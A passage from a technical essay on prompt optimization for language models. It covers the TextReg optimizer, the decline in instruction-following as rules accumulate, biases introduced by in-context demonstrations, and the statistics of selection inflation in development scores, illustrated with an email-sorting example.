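The method itself, also called TextReg, works in three stages. An optimizer starts from written feedback on the model's mistakes. TextReg first has a language model sort each piece of feedback into one of three types: a generalizable rule, a case patch or a change of style. It discards the patches and style changes and rewrites the rest in general terms. Two kinds of evidence guide the sorting. Feedback tied to particular names, quantities or rare conditions counts as a likely patch, while feedback that resembles a rule accepted earlier counts as more general. (The program keeps a running list of accepted rules, the RuleBank, for this purpose.)

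Some patches still get into the prompt, so the next stage compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, or its rules seem to have narrowed, a model writes instructions for shortening or broadening it. A final rewrite combines these instructions with the correction the task needs, and the correction takes priority if the two can't be reconciled.

### Results on harder versions of the task

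The experiments optimized prompts on three tasks: ordering three objects from clues, tracking three objects through a series of swaps, and solving grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The prompts were then tested on versions of the first two tasks with five and seven objects, and on two other sets of arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, ran the prompts during optimization, and GPT-4o wrote the feedback and revisions. Four other small models ran the prompts in the final tests. The comparison included two existing optimizers, TextGrad and REVOLVE, and a fixed prompt that told the model to think step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four test models.

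| Test task | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 64.1 |

On the ordering task, both older optimizers did worse than an unoptimized prompt, and even TextReg beat it by only about two points. TextReg's clear gains were on the tracking task. On the arithmetic tests, it scored about the same as the unoptimized prompt.

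TextGrad's prompts transferred worse than TextReg's, but they scored higher on held-out three-object problems, by 0.7 points for ordering and 3.8 for tracking. A team testing only on the original task would therefore have had trouble detecting the problem.

Prompt length explains only part of the difference in accuracy. Over 12 rounds of optimization, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to an average of 351, and accuracy on the seven-object tasks fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. REVOLVE's prompts were shorter, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%. TextGrad with a simple length penalty also scored below TextReg on all four tasks in the table.

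Some of TextReg's advantage came from extra computation, since it called GPT-4o about twice as often as the other optimizers. Its lead shrank to between 0.5 and 5.4 points when TextGrad could choose among several candidate revisions, which took slightly more calls than TextReg used. The experiments show that a prompt can improve on the problems used to revise it and get worse on slightly larger ones, but they don't directly show that narrow rules caused the losses, because nobody measured the scope of the final rules.

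### What a long list of rules costs

A long list of rules may be hard to follow even if every rule is sensible. The best-known test of this is IFScale, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). A model has to write a business report that includes up to 500 given words, and each word counts as one instruction. The best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when given all 500. Models also tended to favor instructions near the start of the list. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes the three patterns of decline: some models were nearly perfect up to a threshold and then got worse, others declined steadily, and the weakest dropped off quickly from the start.

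Those figures are out of date. In May 2026, the evaluation company Arize repeated the test on newer models. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, the newer models did so well with 500 words that the company had to build a list of 10,000. When given 5,000 words, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them. A developer might conclude that models can now follow any number of rules.

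GPT-5.5 did far worse on a different test. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave models prompts that combined up to 12 rules, drawn from 36 kinds, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Software checked every answer and screened out combinations that no answer could satisfy. GPT-5.5 came first among 15 models, but it followed all the rules in a prompt less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

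The two results are compatible because Arize counted the share of words included, while Vasileva gave credit only for answers that satisfied every rule. A required word can also go almost anywhere in a report, whereas a ban on a letter limits every sentence. Vasileva found that each additional rule reduced compliance with rules about structure about twice as much as compliance with rules about words.

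The strict score falls quickly because failures on different rules are nearly independent. If a model follows each of $k$ rules with probability $q$, it follows all of them with probability about $q^k$. A model that follows each of ten rules 95% of the time follows all ten only about 60% of the time. Planning the answer first did not help Vasileva's models, and letting them correct themselves or make five attempts helped them follow only one or two more rules.

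*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found the same kind of collapse with longer lists. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays when there were 10 rules, in 24% when there were 40, and in none when there were 80. Presenting the rules as bullets, plain text, prose or a table did not prevent the collapse.

These tests probably exaggerate the harm of case patches. In each test, every rule applies to every answer, while the kettle rule matters only when someone mentions a kettle. A model given an email team's 80 patches has to work out which ones apply, but it doesn't have to satisfy all 80 at once. AgentIF, a benchmark Kutomanov describes, is closer to this situation because it uses long instructions from real agent applications, including conditional ones. The best model in that study completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

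Patches can also contradict each other. If a courier breaks a kettle and the customer wants a refund, the kettle rule gives "delivery" and the courier rule gives "refund". Three rules form three pairs, but 20 form 190, and a developer who adds the twentieth is unlikely to check it against the other 19. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) finds that such conflicts are an important reason performance falls as instructions accumulate, and presents a tool that scores how much the instructions in a prompt conflict.

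Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, show how following one instruction can make a model break several others. They gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a data format for software. Answering in JSON made the model break four others, such as those requiring a heading and all-lowercase text, and it gave no warning that it had dropped them. With 20 randomly chosen instructions, the share that models followed fell from about 96% to between 20 and 60%, though some of those combinations were impossible for any model to follow.

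Anand and Chattaraj also had a model reorganize the list by merging overlapping rules and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. This raised the share of instructions followed by 11 points for GPT-5-mini but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of their three main models. Reorganizing a list of patches may therefore help a weaker model follow it. But a model that follows the login rule more faithfully will misfile more emails like the one about the towels.

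### When the model has overfitted to familiar instructions

Researchers also use "overfitting to instructions" to describe a problem with the model's training rather than the developer's prompt. A model trained to follow certain kinds of instruction well may still do poorly on kinds that were rare in its training.

The evidence comes mainly from comparing two benchmarks. IFEval, from 2023, uses 25 types of instruction that software can check, such as writing more than 400 words. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7% and 31.3%.

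Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's instructions. But they also set out to make the new instructions challenging, so some of the drop in scores reflects difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. One of their training experiments separates the two better. A model trained on IFEval's instructions with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range or on a wider range that included it. The wider range often worked best, which suggests that variety in training helps a model learn the instruction itself and not just the familiar numbers.

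Scores on IFBench have since risen, though unevenly. In May, Ai2 (2026) reported 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, while the leading Claude models scored between 54 and 59%. Grok 4.3 has the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, at 83.3%. IFBench's instructions have been public since 2025, so they may be more familiar to newer models than they were to the first ones tested.

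A rule that works in one wording may also fail in a slightly different one. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models ten close variants of each IFEval task and counted a success only if they passed all ten. The best open model fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the weakest model from 58.0% to 22.2%. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring. A model with an independent 92.1% chance of passing each variant would pass all ten only 44% of the time, so the best open model was more consistent than chance alone would predict.

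A developer needs to know whether a failure comes from the instruction or the model. If the login rule misdirects an email, the model has followed a bad instruction, and the remedy is a better one. If the prompt asks for a reply of exactly 50 words and the model writes 58, the instruction may be fine, and adding a rule about that reply will probably not help much. A different model, or software that checks the length and triggers another attempt, is more likely to help.

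### Telling an exception from a patch

Some narrow rules belong in a prompt because the task has real exceptions. Suppose the shop's accounts team handles all questions about gift cards, including refund requests. A model couldn't work that out from a general principle, so the prompt needs the rule "Emails about gift cards go to account", even if only one email in 100 mentions a gift card.

An optimizer that always prefers short, general prompts will lose such details. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this tendency "brevity bias" and argues that it does the most harm in work that depends on detailed knowledge, such as programming or tasks with many steps. In a case study on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, a model had to rewrite its accumulated notes in full at every step. As the notes grew long, it condensed them into much shorter summaries, and performance fell sharply. *TextReg*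 does not reject a specialized rule merely for being narrow or long. But its first filter would probably discard the gift-card rule, which concerns one uncommon situation and would have no earlier support in the RuleBank.

Scope can't separate the two, because it measures how often a rule applies and not how often it is right when it does. Write a rule as "if an email has feature $C$, choose group $A$". Its scope is roughly $P(C)$, the share of emails with that feature. What distinguishes an exception from a patch is

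$$P(A \text{ is the right group} \mid C),$$

the share of emails with that feature for which the rule gives the right answer. The kettle and gift-card rules may each apply to one email in 100. The gift-card rule is right every time, because it states how the shop works. The kettle rule is right only when the customer happens to be asking about delivery. Even the tomato rule could be a sound exception if the people who wrote the counting task always treat tomatoes as vegetables.

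A team can test a new rule before keeping it. Someone who knows the business first tries to give a reason for the rule without mentioning the email that prompted it, such as "The accounts team handles gift cards." The team then collects or writes perhaps ten new emails that the rule applies to but in which customers want different things, such as having a kettle delivered, refunded, repaired or taken off an order. A colleague who hasn't seen the rule decides where each email belongs. If the rule would send several of them elsewhere, it is a patch, and the team should look for what the original failure has in common with others.

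A rule that passes may still be unnecessary. Running the new emails with and without the rule shows whether the model needs it. Running a few similar emails that lack the feature shows whether the rule has side effects. For the gift-card rule, one such email might be from a customer who paid for a toaster with a gift card and asks when the toaster will arrive. If the model now answers "account", the exception is real but its wording is too broad. "Emails asking about a gift card's balance or a refund for one go to account" would be safer.

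A small test, such as one with ten emails, is better at exposing a bad rule than at confirming a good one. Ten randomly drawn emails will almost always catch a rule that is wrong for 30% of the emails it covers, but a rule that is wrong for only 5% will pass more often than not. The team also has to think of the right variations. If nobody imagines a customer mentioning a login while asking for a refund, the team will approve the login rule again.

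## How examples inside the prompt steer the model

Instead of writing a rule for each failure, the email team could put some of its 20 emails into the prompt with the right answers. Such examples are often easier to produce than a description. Two or three can show a format, length and tone that would take a paragraph to specify, and can show how to handle a borderline case before anyone has worked out the principle behind it.

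But a demonstration also has features the team never thought about, and the model has no sure way to tell which ones matter. If every sample email is about kitchenware, the topic could be part of the task or an accident of which emails someone picked. One developer Liang and colleagues interviewed complained that a model "over-indexes" on examples.

### Short, angry refund requests

Suppose the team removes its case patches and adds eight demonstrations, two for each group. Both refund requests are short and angry, such as "Charged twice. Disgraceful. Refund me TODAY." The other six emails are calm and a paragraph long. Two rules now fit all eight: sort by what the customer wants, or treat short, angry emails as refund requests and longer, calmer ones as something else. The rules disagree about new emails like these:

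| New email | Right group | Group its style suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to trouble you. My sister already owns this lamp, so I wondered whether I might return it and have my money back." | refund | one of the other three |
| "Three weeks. No parcel. Useless!" | delivery | refund |
| "Locked out AGAIN. Fix it!" | account | refund |
| "Does ANYONE there answer the phone?" | other | refund |

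If the refund requests among the team's 20 emails are all short and angry, and the rest are not, the team can't tell from the development score which rule the model has picked up.

A model can do harm even if it only partly adopts the wrong rule. Say 300 of every 1,000 incoming emails ask for a refund, 180 of those are calm, and 70 of the other 700 emails are short and angry. Sorting by style alone would put 250 emails in the wrong group. A model that let style override the request in one in ten of those 250 would misfile 25.

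Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 correctly labeled demonstrations of sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They then changed the sentiment of the demonstrations, often by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", now labeled negative. Every demonstration was still correct, but the set had a pattern that the test sentences lacked. With all 32 rewritten, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts, such as a sentence about the sun rising, reduced accuracy much less, so losing good examples doesn't explain the drop.

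The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, both from 2026, were almost unaffected. The pattern was also easy to resist, because the prompt named the task and sentiment analysis is familiar to any language model. The shop's four groups are less familiar, so a model may have to rely more on the demonstrations to learn what belongs in each.

### Labels, order and copying

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), the classic study of these biases, found that GPT-3 favored answers that appeared often in the demonstrations (majority-label bias) or near their end (recency bias). Neither effect depends on what the demonstrations mean.

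On a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model in the study repeated one of the demonstrated answers 50.2% of the time, although those answers were correct for only 24.7% of the questions. On sentiment analysis, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time after three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one, so the most recent demonstration could outweigh the majority. Changing only the order of four demonstrations could move its accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

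Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the text to classify with "N/A". After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 rated this empty input 61.8% likely to be positive. They then corrected for the bias by dividing each answer's probability by its probability on the empty input:

$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A})}.$$

A review that the model rated 60% positive would score 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer would change to negative. This correction improved average accuracy by up to 30 points. It requires the model's probabilities, so developers can't apply it to every current model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for example, tells developers to leave out the settings that request these probabilities.

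The order of examples matters much less in newer models, though it still has some effect. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples per task, each in ten orders. Accuracy varied by about 2.0 points (the average standard deviation) when they reordered a set, and by about 2.3 when they changed the set but kept the order fixed. They tested small open models and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to the order of examples than to the choice of examples.

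Reordering the examples in a prompt can change individual answers even when the average stays the same. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined small open models and found that shuffling 12 demonstrations made no difference on average but noticeably shifted the model's preference between labels on half of the prompts. The models were still biased toward the last label, but internal components canceled the bias. When the researchers disabled 24 of those components, the recency bias returned.

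Li and colleagues also tried 128 orders of the demonstrations on development examples to find a good one. On test questions from the same source, the winning order did nearly as well as the best order they could have chosen using the test answers. But the best order for one set of math problems did no better on another set than a typical random order. Tuning the order of demonstrations fits the prompt to one source of examples, just as tuning the wording does.

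### How many examples, and for which models

Adding demonstrations can also lower accuracy. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel et al., 2025) tested how well seven models classify software requirements when given up to 160 demonstrations chosen for similarity to each input. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with roughly 5 to 20 demonstrations, then slowly got worse as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and the smallest model got worse from the start.

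Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found even less uniform results in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* They asked five small or inexpensive models to sort news articles into four topics and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored highest with eight demonstrations, at 0.897. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.907 with none, 0.635 with two and 0.781 with eight. Label bias could explain part of that dip, because two demonstrations can show at most two of the four topics. Dwivedi and Soni also listed the demonstrations by topic every time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of number and order.

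Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have a reputation for doing worse when the prompt includes examples. Much of that reputation comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open reasoning model, which warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the output format instead. The report gives no figures to support the warning, which doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. Examples may have helped so much because the boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention.

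Adding three demonstrations to the prompt barely changed how accurately GPT-5 predicted which research idea would succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that accuracy went from 57.7% to 57.9% at low reasoning effort, from 59.6% to 59.0% at medium and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high.

Stronger models can still learn a lot from demonstrations when the task calls for it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave three recent commercial models a puzzle that required tracking positions in a network of fruit names, with reasoning switched off or set low. All three did substantially better with demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 of them. A control experiment showed that the models were not just ruling out wrong answers.

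The crude biases toward frequent or recent labels have weakened since GPT-3, and the largest recent models can ignore a misleading style when they already know the task. Their ability to infer a rule from examples has not weakened, and they could also infer an accidental rule. The risk is probably greatest where the examples supply something the instructions leave out. None of these studies tested accidental patterns, label balance or example order on the largest commercial models, so a team using one of those models has to check for these effects itself.

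### The case for using demonstrations

None of this is a good reason to avoid demonstrations. The novices who worked on the cooking chatbot mostly avoided them and probably missed an easy improvement. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, one demonstration raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.525 to 0.865, although the score fell back to 0.553 with eight.

Demonstrations can also replace a lot of training data. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used a Mistral model to detect online promotion of illegal goods and services. With 200 demonstrations in the prompt, the model reached 94.4% accuracy. Retraining part of the model on 4,480 labeled examples gave 95.2% at best. The order of the demonstrations also mattered less in larger sets. Shuffling eight demonstrations changed the score by about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, while shuffling 64 changed it by less than 0.01.

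Examples help the model through the same influence that biases it. In one condition, the researchers swapped the labels, marking harmless posts "illicit" and illicit posts "benign". With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the model did poorly because it kept relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. With 32 or more, it learned the reversed labels about as well as the normal ones.

### What the laboratories advise

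The three largest American laboratories all recommend varied examples, but they differ on how many to use.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends examples that closely match the real use, cover edge cases and vary enough that the model doesn't pick up "unintended patterns". Anthropic has suggested three to five examples for best results, and stated on an older page that more examples improve performance, especially on complex tasks.

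Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* tells developers to experiment with the number of examples, because too few may have no effect and too many can make the model overfit. It also says to always accompany examples with clear instructions, because without them a model may pick up the wrong pattern. The email team, for instance, would state that an email's group depends on what the customer wants, regardless of tone.

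OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests "a handful" of examples with diverse inputs. An OpenAI help page recommends trying a prompt with no examples first, then adding a couple, and training a custom version of the model only if both fail. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the same order of steps from OpenAI's advice on reasoning models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 doesn't recommend a particular number or variety of examples.

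Three to five examples allow little variety, because they can't include even two emails for each of the shop's four groups. With eight, the team could include one short, angry email and one long, calm one per group, so style would no longer predict the answer. Covering every combination would take 16 examples if the team added a second feature, such as whether the customer names a product, and 32 if it added a third. In practice, a team can balance the two or three features most likely to mislead the model without including every combination, and use instructions and testing for the rest.

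### Testing for imitation

Demonstrations in the prompt can make evaluation scores misleading. If the test emails resemble the demonstrations, a high score may show only that the model can imitate them.

The extreme case is a test email that is also in the prompt. *Seeing the Unseen* placed an exact copy of each test item, with its answer, among up to 127 unrelated demonstrations. Mistral, Llama and Phi-3-small models stayed almost perfectly accurate, presumably because they repeated the answer from the copy. If eight of the team's 20 emails are now demonstrations, results on those eight show almost nothing about how the model handles new emails, so the team should leave them out of the score.

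Near copies inflate a score in the same way, though less obviously. If a share $s$ of the test emails resemble a demonstration, then

$$\text{test score} = s\,a_{\text{near}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{far}},$$

where $a_{\text{near}}$ is the accuracy on those emails and $a_{\text{far}}$ is the accuracy on the rest. Suppose these are 98% and 80%. A test in which 90% of the emails resemble a demonstration gives a score of 96%. If only 40% of the emails in the live inbox do, the prompt will get 87% of them right.

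The team should therefore score the two kinds of email separately. Software can help find the unfamiliar ones. Tang and colleagues picked demonstrations by their overlap in wording with each input, and the same calculation can pick out the held-out emails that overlap least with any demonstration. It won't detect differences in tone, so somebody also has to read the emails. The team then changes the demonstrations and scores both kinds again:

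- Remove them, first all at once and then one group at a time.
- Swap them for other correct emails from the same groups that differ in tone, length and product.
- Reorder them several times, so that a different group comes last each time.

Before comparing results, the team should run the unchanged prompt a few times to see how much the score varies on its own.

Qiu and colleagues give a formula for the value of one demonstration. On a given kind of input $Q$, the utility of demonstration $i$ is

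$$U_Q(i) = \text{error rate without } i - \text{error rate with } i.$$

A positive utility means the demonstration helps. The same demonstration can help with one kind of email and hurt with another. If removing an angry refund request from the prompt raises the error rate on angry refund requests from 2% to 5% but lowers it on calm ones from 20% to 12%, its utility is 3 points for angry requests and −8 for calm ones. A test set containing only angry requests would miss the harm to calm ones.

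*Seeing the Unseen* includes a good example of the removal test. The researchers measured how often the model recognized each of 12 kinds of illicit promotion with no demonstrations, with demonstrations of only the other kinds, and with a few demonstrations of that kind added. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the kinds.

| Kind of promotion | No demonstrations | Other kinds only | This kind included |
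|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 69 | 92 | 96 |
| Fraud | 51 | 88 | 94 |
| Surrogacy | 75 | 76 | 99 |
| Advertisement | 73 | 63 | 92 |

For data theft and fraud, most of the improvement came from demonstrations of other kinds, which is good evidence that the model had learned something general. For surrogacy, nearly all of the improvement depended on demonstrations of surrogacy itself. For advertisement, demonstrations of other kinds were worse than none, and a test that covered only demonstrated kinds would have missed this.

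Demonstrations of the other kinds of illicit post helped with nine of the 12 kinds. Part of that gain may come from a lean toward answering "illicit", which raises accuracy on any test made up entirely of illicit posts. On harmless posts, accuracy fell from 88% with no demonstrations to 84% with both harmless and illicit demonstrations in the prompt. The email team could miss a similar lean toward "refund" if it tests its refund demonstrations only on refund requests, so it also needs to count how many delivery, account and other emails are now labeled "refund".

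## What a score on the development examples can show

The ninth version of the email team's prompt sorted all 20 development emails correctly. How much that score shows depends partly on chance and partly on how the team reached it, and the effect of chance is easier to calculate.

### What an unbroken run of passes rules out

Suppose a finished prompt sorts each incoming email correctly with probability $p$, and the team draws $n$ emails at random. The prompt gets all of them right with probability $p^n$. A prompt that is 74% accurate passes ten out of ten about 5% of the time, and a worse prompt does so less often. Ten passes out of ten therefore support, at 95% confidence, an accuracy of at least 74%. For any unbroken run of $n$ passes, this lower bound is

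$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

Twenty passes raise it to 86%, which still allows about one wrong email in seven.

Showing high reliability takes far more cases than that. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the team needs 299 emails without a failure, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time would get through that many less than 5% of the time. If the prompt gets one email wrong, the team needs 473 emails in total. The "rule of three" estimates the highest plausible failure rate after $n$ passes and no failures as about $3/n$. A score with many failures can still be informative if there are enough cases. For example, 164 correct answers out of 200 put the accuracy between about 76% and 87%.

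These figures assume that the emails are random draws from the inbox and that the team finished the prompt before looking at them. Development examples usually violate both assumptions. The team learns little more from ten complaints about the same late shipment than from one.

### Choosing the best of thirty versions

Suppose instead that the team writes 30 versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that every version would sort exactly 70% of the inbox correctly and, for now, that the versions' errors are unrelated. On 20 emails, a typical version gets 14 right, but the best of the 30 gets about 17.9 right on average, or 89%. The team would report a score 19 points too high, even though no version is better than any other. On 200 emails, the best score would average about 77%.

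This is the selection effect, also known in statistics as the winner's curse, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes. A standard approximation gives the size of the effect. For $k$ versions with true accuracy $p$, scored on $n$ examples,

$$\text{expected best score} \approx p + E_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of a single score, about 10 points for 20 emails and 3 for 200. $E_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.03 for four versions, 1.77 for 16 and 2.04 for 30. The formula's result is slightly too high for very small sets because a normal curve extends beyond a perfect score. For 30 versions and 20 emails, it gives 91% rather than 89%.

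The table gives the inflation in percentage points for versions that are all 70% accurate.

| Versions compared | 20 emails | 200 emails | 2,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 30 | 21 | 7 | 2 |

Testing 30 prompt versions instead of four doubles the inflation in the score, while using ten times as many emails cuts it by about two-thirds. A team that wants an accurate score therefore gains more from collecting more emails than from testing fewer versions.

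In practice, the team scores every version on the same emails, so the scores are correlated. An easy set raises all the scores together, and only the error specific to one version can help it win. If the scores have correlation $\rho$, that error makes up a share $1-\rho$ of the variance, so the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For the 30 versions on 200 emails, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 6.6 points to 4.7. With a correlation of 0.9, which seems plausible for versions that differ by a few words, it is about two points. The shared error stays in the score, however, so if the emails are easy, the winner will look too good no matter how few versions the team compared.

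Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner may deserve part of its lead. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, express the real part as

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the versions' true accuracies and $e$ is the standard deviation of the error that belongs to each version alone. Say the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and the scores have an error correlation of 0.5. On 20 emails, $e$ is about 7 points, and only a third of the winner's lead over the average version is real. On 200 emails, $e$ is about 2 points and more than four-fifths of the lead is real.

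The lower bound on accuracy also needs a correction. A 95% lower bound has a 5% risk of being too high, and a team that tests nine finished versions can divide that risk equally among them. If one of the nine then gets 20 out of 20, its bound is $(0.05/9)^{1/20}$, or 77% instead of 86%. The corrected bound is valid whether or not the scores are correlated.

But the email team wrote the kettle, courier and login rules along the way to fix particular emails in the set, and a correction for nine versions doesn't cover that.

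### How large the inflation is in practice

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse directly by having small Qwen models revise their own instructions. The tasks included classifying questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving grade-school math problems. In each round, the model received four examples of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best of these replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection items. Hu and Tang kept a separate set of 600 items out of this selection process.

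In a preregistered study, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection items than on the held-out ones when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. After 11 to 20 rounds, the average inflation was 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. These averages subtract any difference that the starting instruction already showed between the two sets. The standard error halves each time the number of items quadruples. The inflation roughly halved from 16 to 64 items, as this predicts, but fell by more than half from 64 to 256.

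The inflation was large partly because there was little real improvement to find. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but in exploratory runs only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. When most rewrites are harmful, luck usually explains much of why the best of four scores highest on 16 items. On other items, the winner kept between 1 and 51% of its measured lead over the average rewrite.

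Existing optimizers have the same problem. With 16 validation items, the scores reported by GEPA, which rewrites prompts by reflecting on failures, overstated the gain by up to 26 points. Those reported by MIPROv2, which searches for both instructions and demonstrations, overstated it by up to 7. Hu and Tang found that a larger selection set reliably made the score more accurate but did not always produce a better prompt. Held-out gains grew with the size of the set for question classification but not for math.

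Even thousands of examples can be too few if the score used to pick the winner depends on a small part of them. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments on a test set of 3,584. They grouped comments by the identity mentioned, such as a religion or race, which gave eight groups of about 400 comments each, and scored each prompt by its lowest accuracy on any group. The best prompt beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points on this measure, but chance alone would have given the best of 36 a gain of 2.7.

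To estimate the effect of chance, Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 random resamples from the same comments and scored every prompt on each one. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that on average none was better than the starting prompt, and then recorded the largest remaining gain in each resample. Because all the prompts were scored on the same resampled comments, the estimate includes the correlation between their scores without requiring a guess at $\rho$. A team can run this check on results it already has, and some gains pass it. On another task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, the gain of the best of 33 prompts was larger than chance would explain.

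### One example gained, ten examples apart

The two prompts that tied on 24 development examples in *More Debate, Same Evidence* are both rewrites of instructions for three copies of GPT-5.5, which play different roles in a debate over each claim. The original prompts got 15 of the 24 examples right, and each rewrite got 16. On the 120 held-out examples, the original prompts got 64 right, one rewrite got 71 and the other got 61. Although both rewrites gained one example in development, one improved held-out accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and the other lowered it by 2.5.

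Both rewrites did worse on the held-out examples than in development, but overfitting may not be the only reason. The original prompts also dropped, from 62.5 to 53.3%, though the optimizer had not changed them. The 24 development examples were probably easier than the other 120, or the original prompts did well on them by chance. The better rewrite dropped slightly less than the original prompts did, and the worse one dropped about seven points more.

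Even the ranking of the two rewrites is uncertain. Rerunning the original prompts changed their held-out score by about 3.3 points. The better rewrite gained 5 points on a second set of 120 examples, which is encouraging, but its first result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested. The case is stronger evidence that 24 examples are too few to rank prompts than that either rewrite overfitted.

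### Answers fixed and answers broken

Mitra and Mahmud found average gains of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test, but the runs varied widely. The table shows five of them, with the number of test answers each revision fixed and broke.

| Task and model | Validation gain (points) | Test gain (points) | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 20.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
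| Competition math, GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.3 | 23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.3 | 26.3 | 10 | 0 |

In the first run, the validation score went from 19 to 24 out of 25, while the test score went from 35 to 36 out of 49. In the last two runs, the test gain was larger than the validation gain. The gain on a validation set of 14 to 32 questions, the range in these experiments, can therefore overstate or understate the gain on the test. Twelve of the 17 revised prompts improved on validation, and three of those did worse on the test, each by one question.

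The counts of fixed and broken answers help separate a real gain from a lucky one. If a revision had no overall effect, each changed answer would be about equally likely to be fixed or broken, and the net change would typically be about the square root of the number of changes. The hearsay revision for GPT-4.1 Mini changed 13 answers, so chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 3.6, well above the actual gain of one. The revision for following instructions changed 14 answers, for a net gain of ten. Fourteen coin tosses would split 12 to 2 or more unevenly only about 1.3% of the time. The net score alone is not enough to make this comparison, because a net gain of one can come from one changed answer or from 13.

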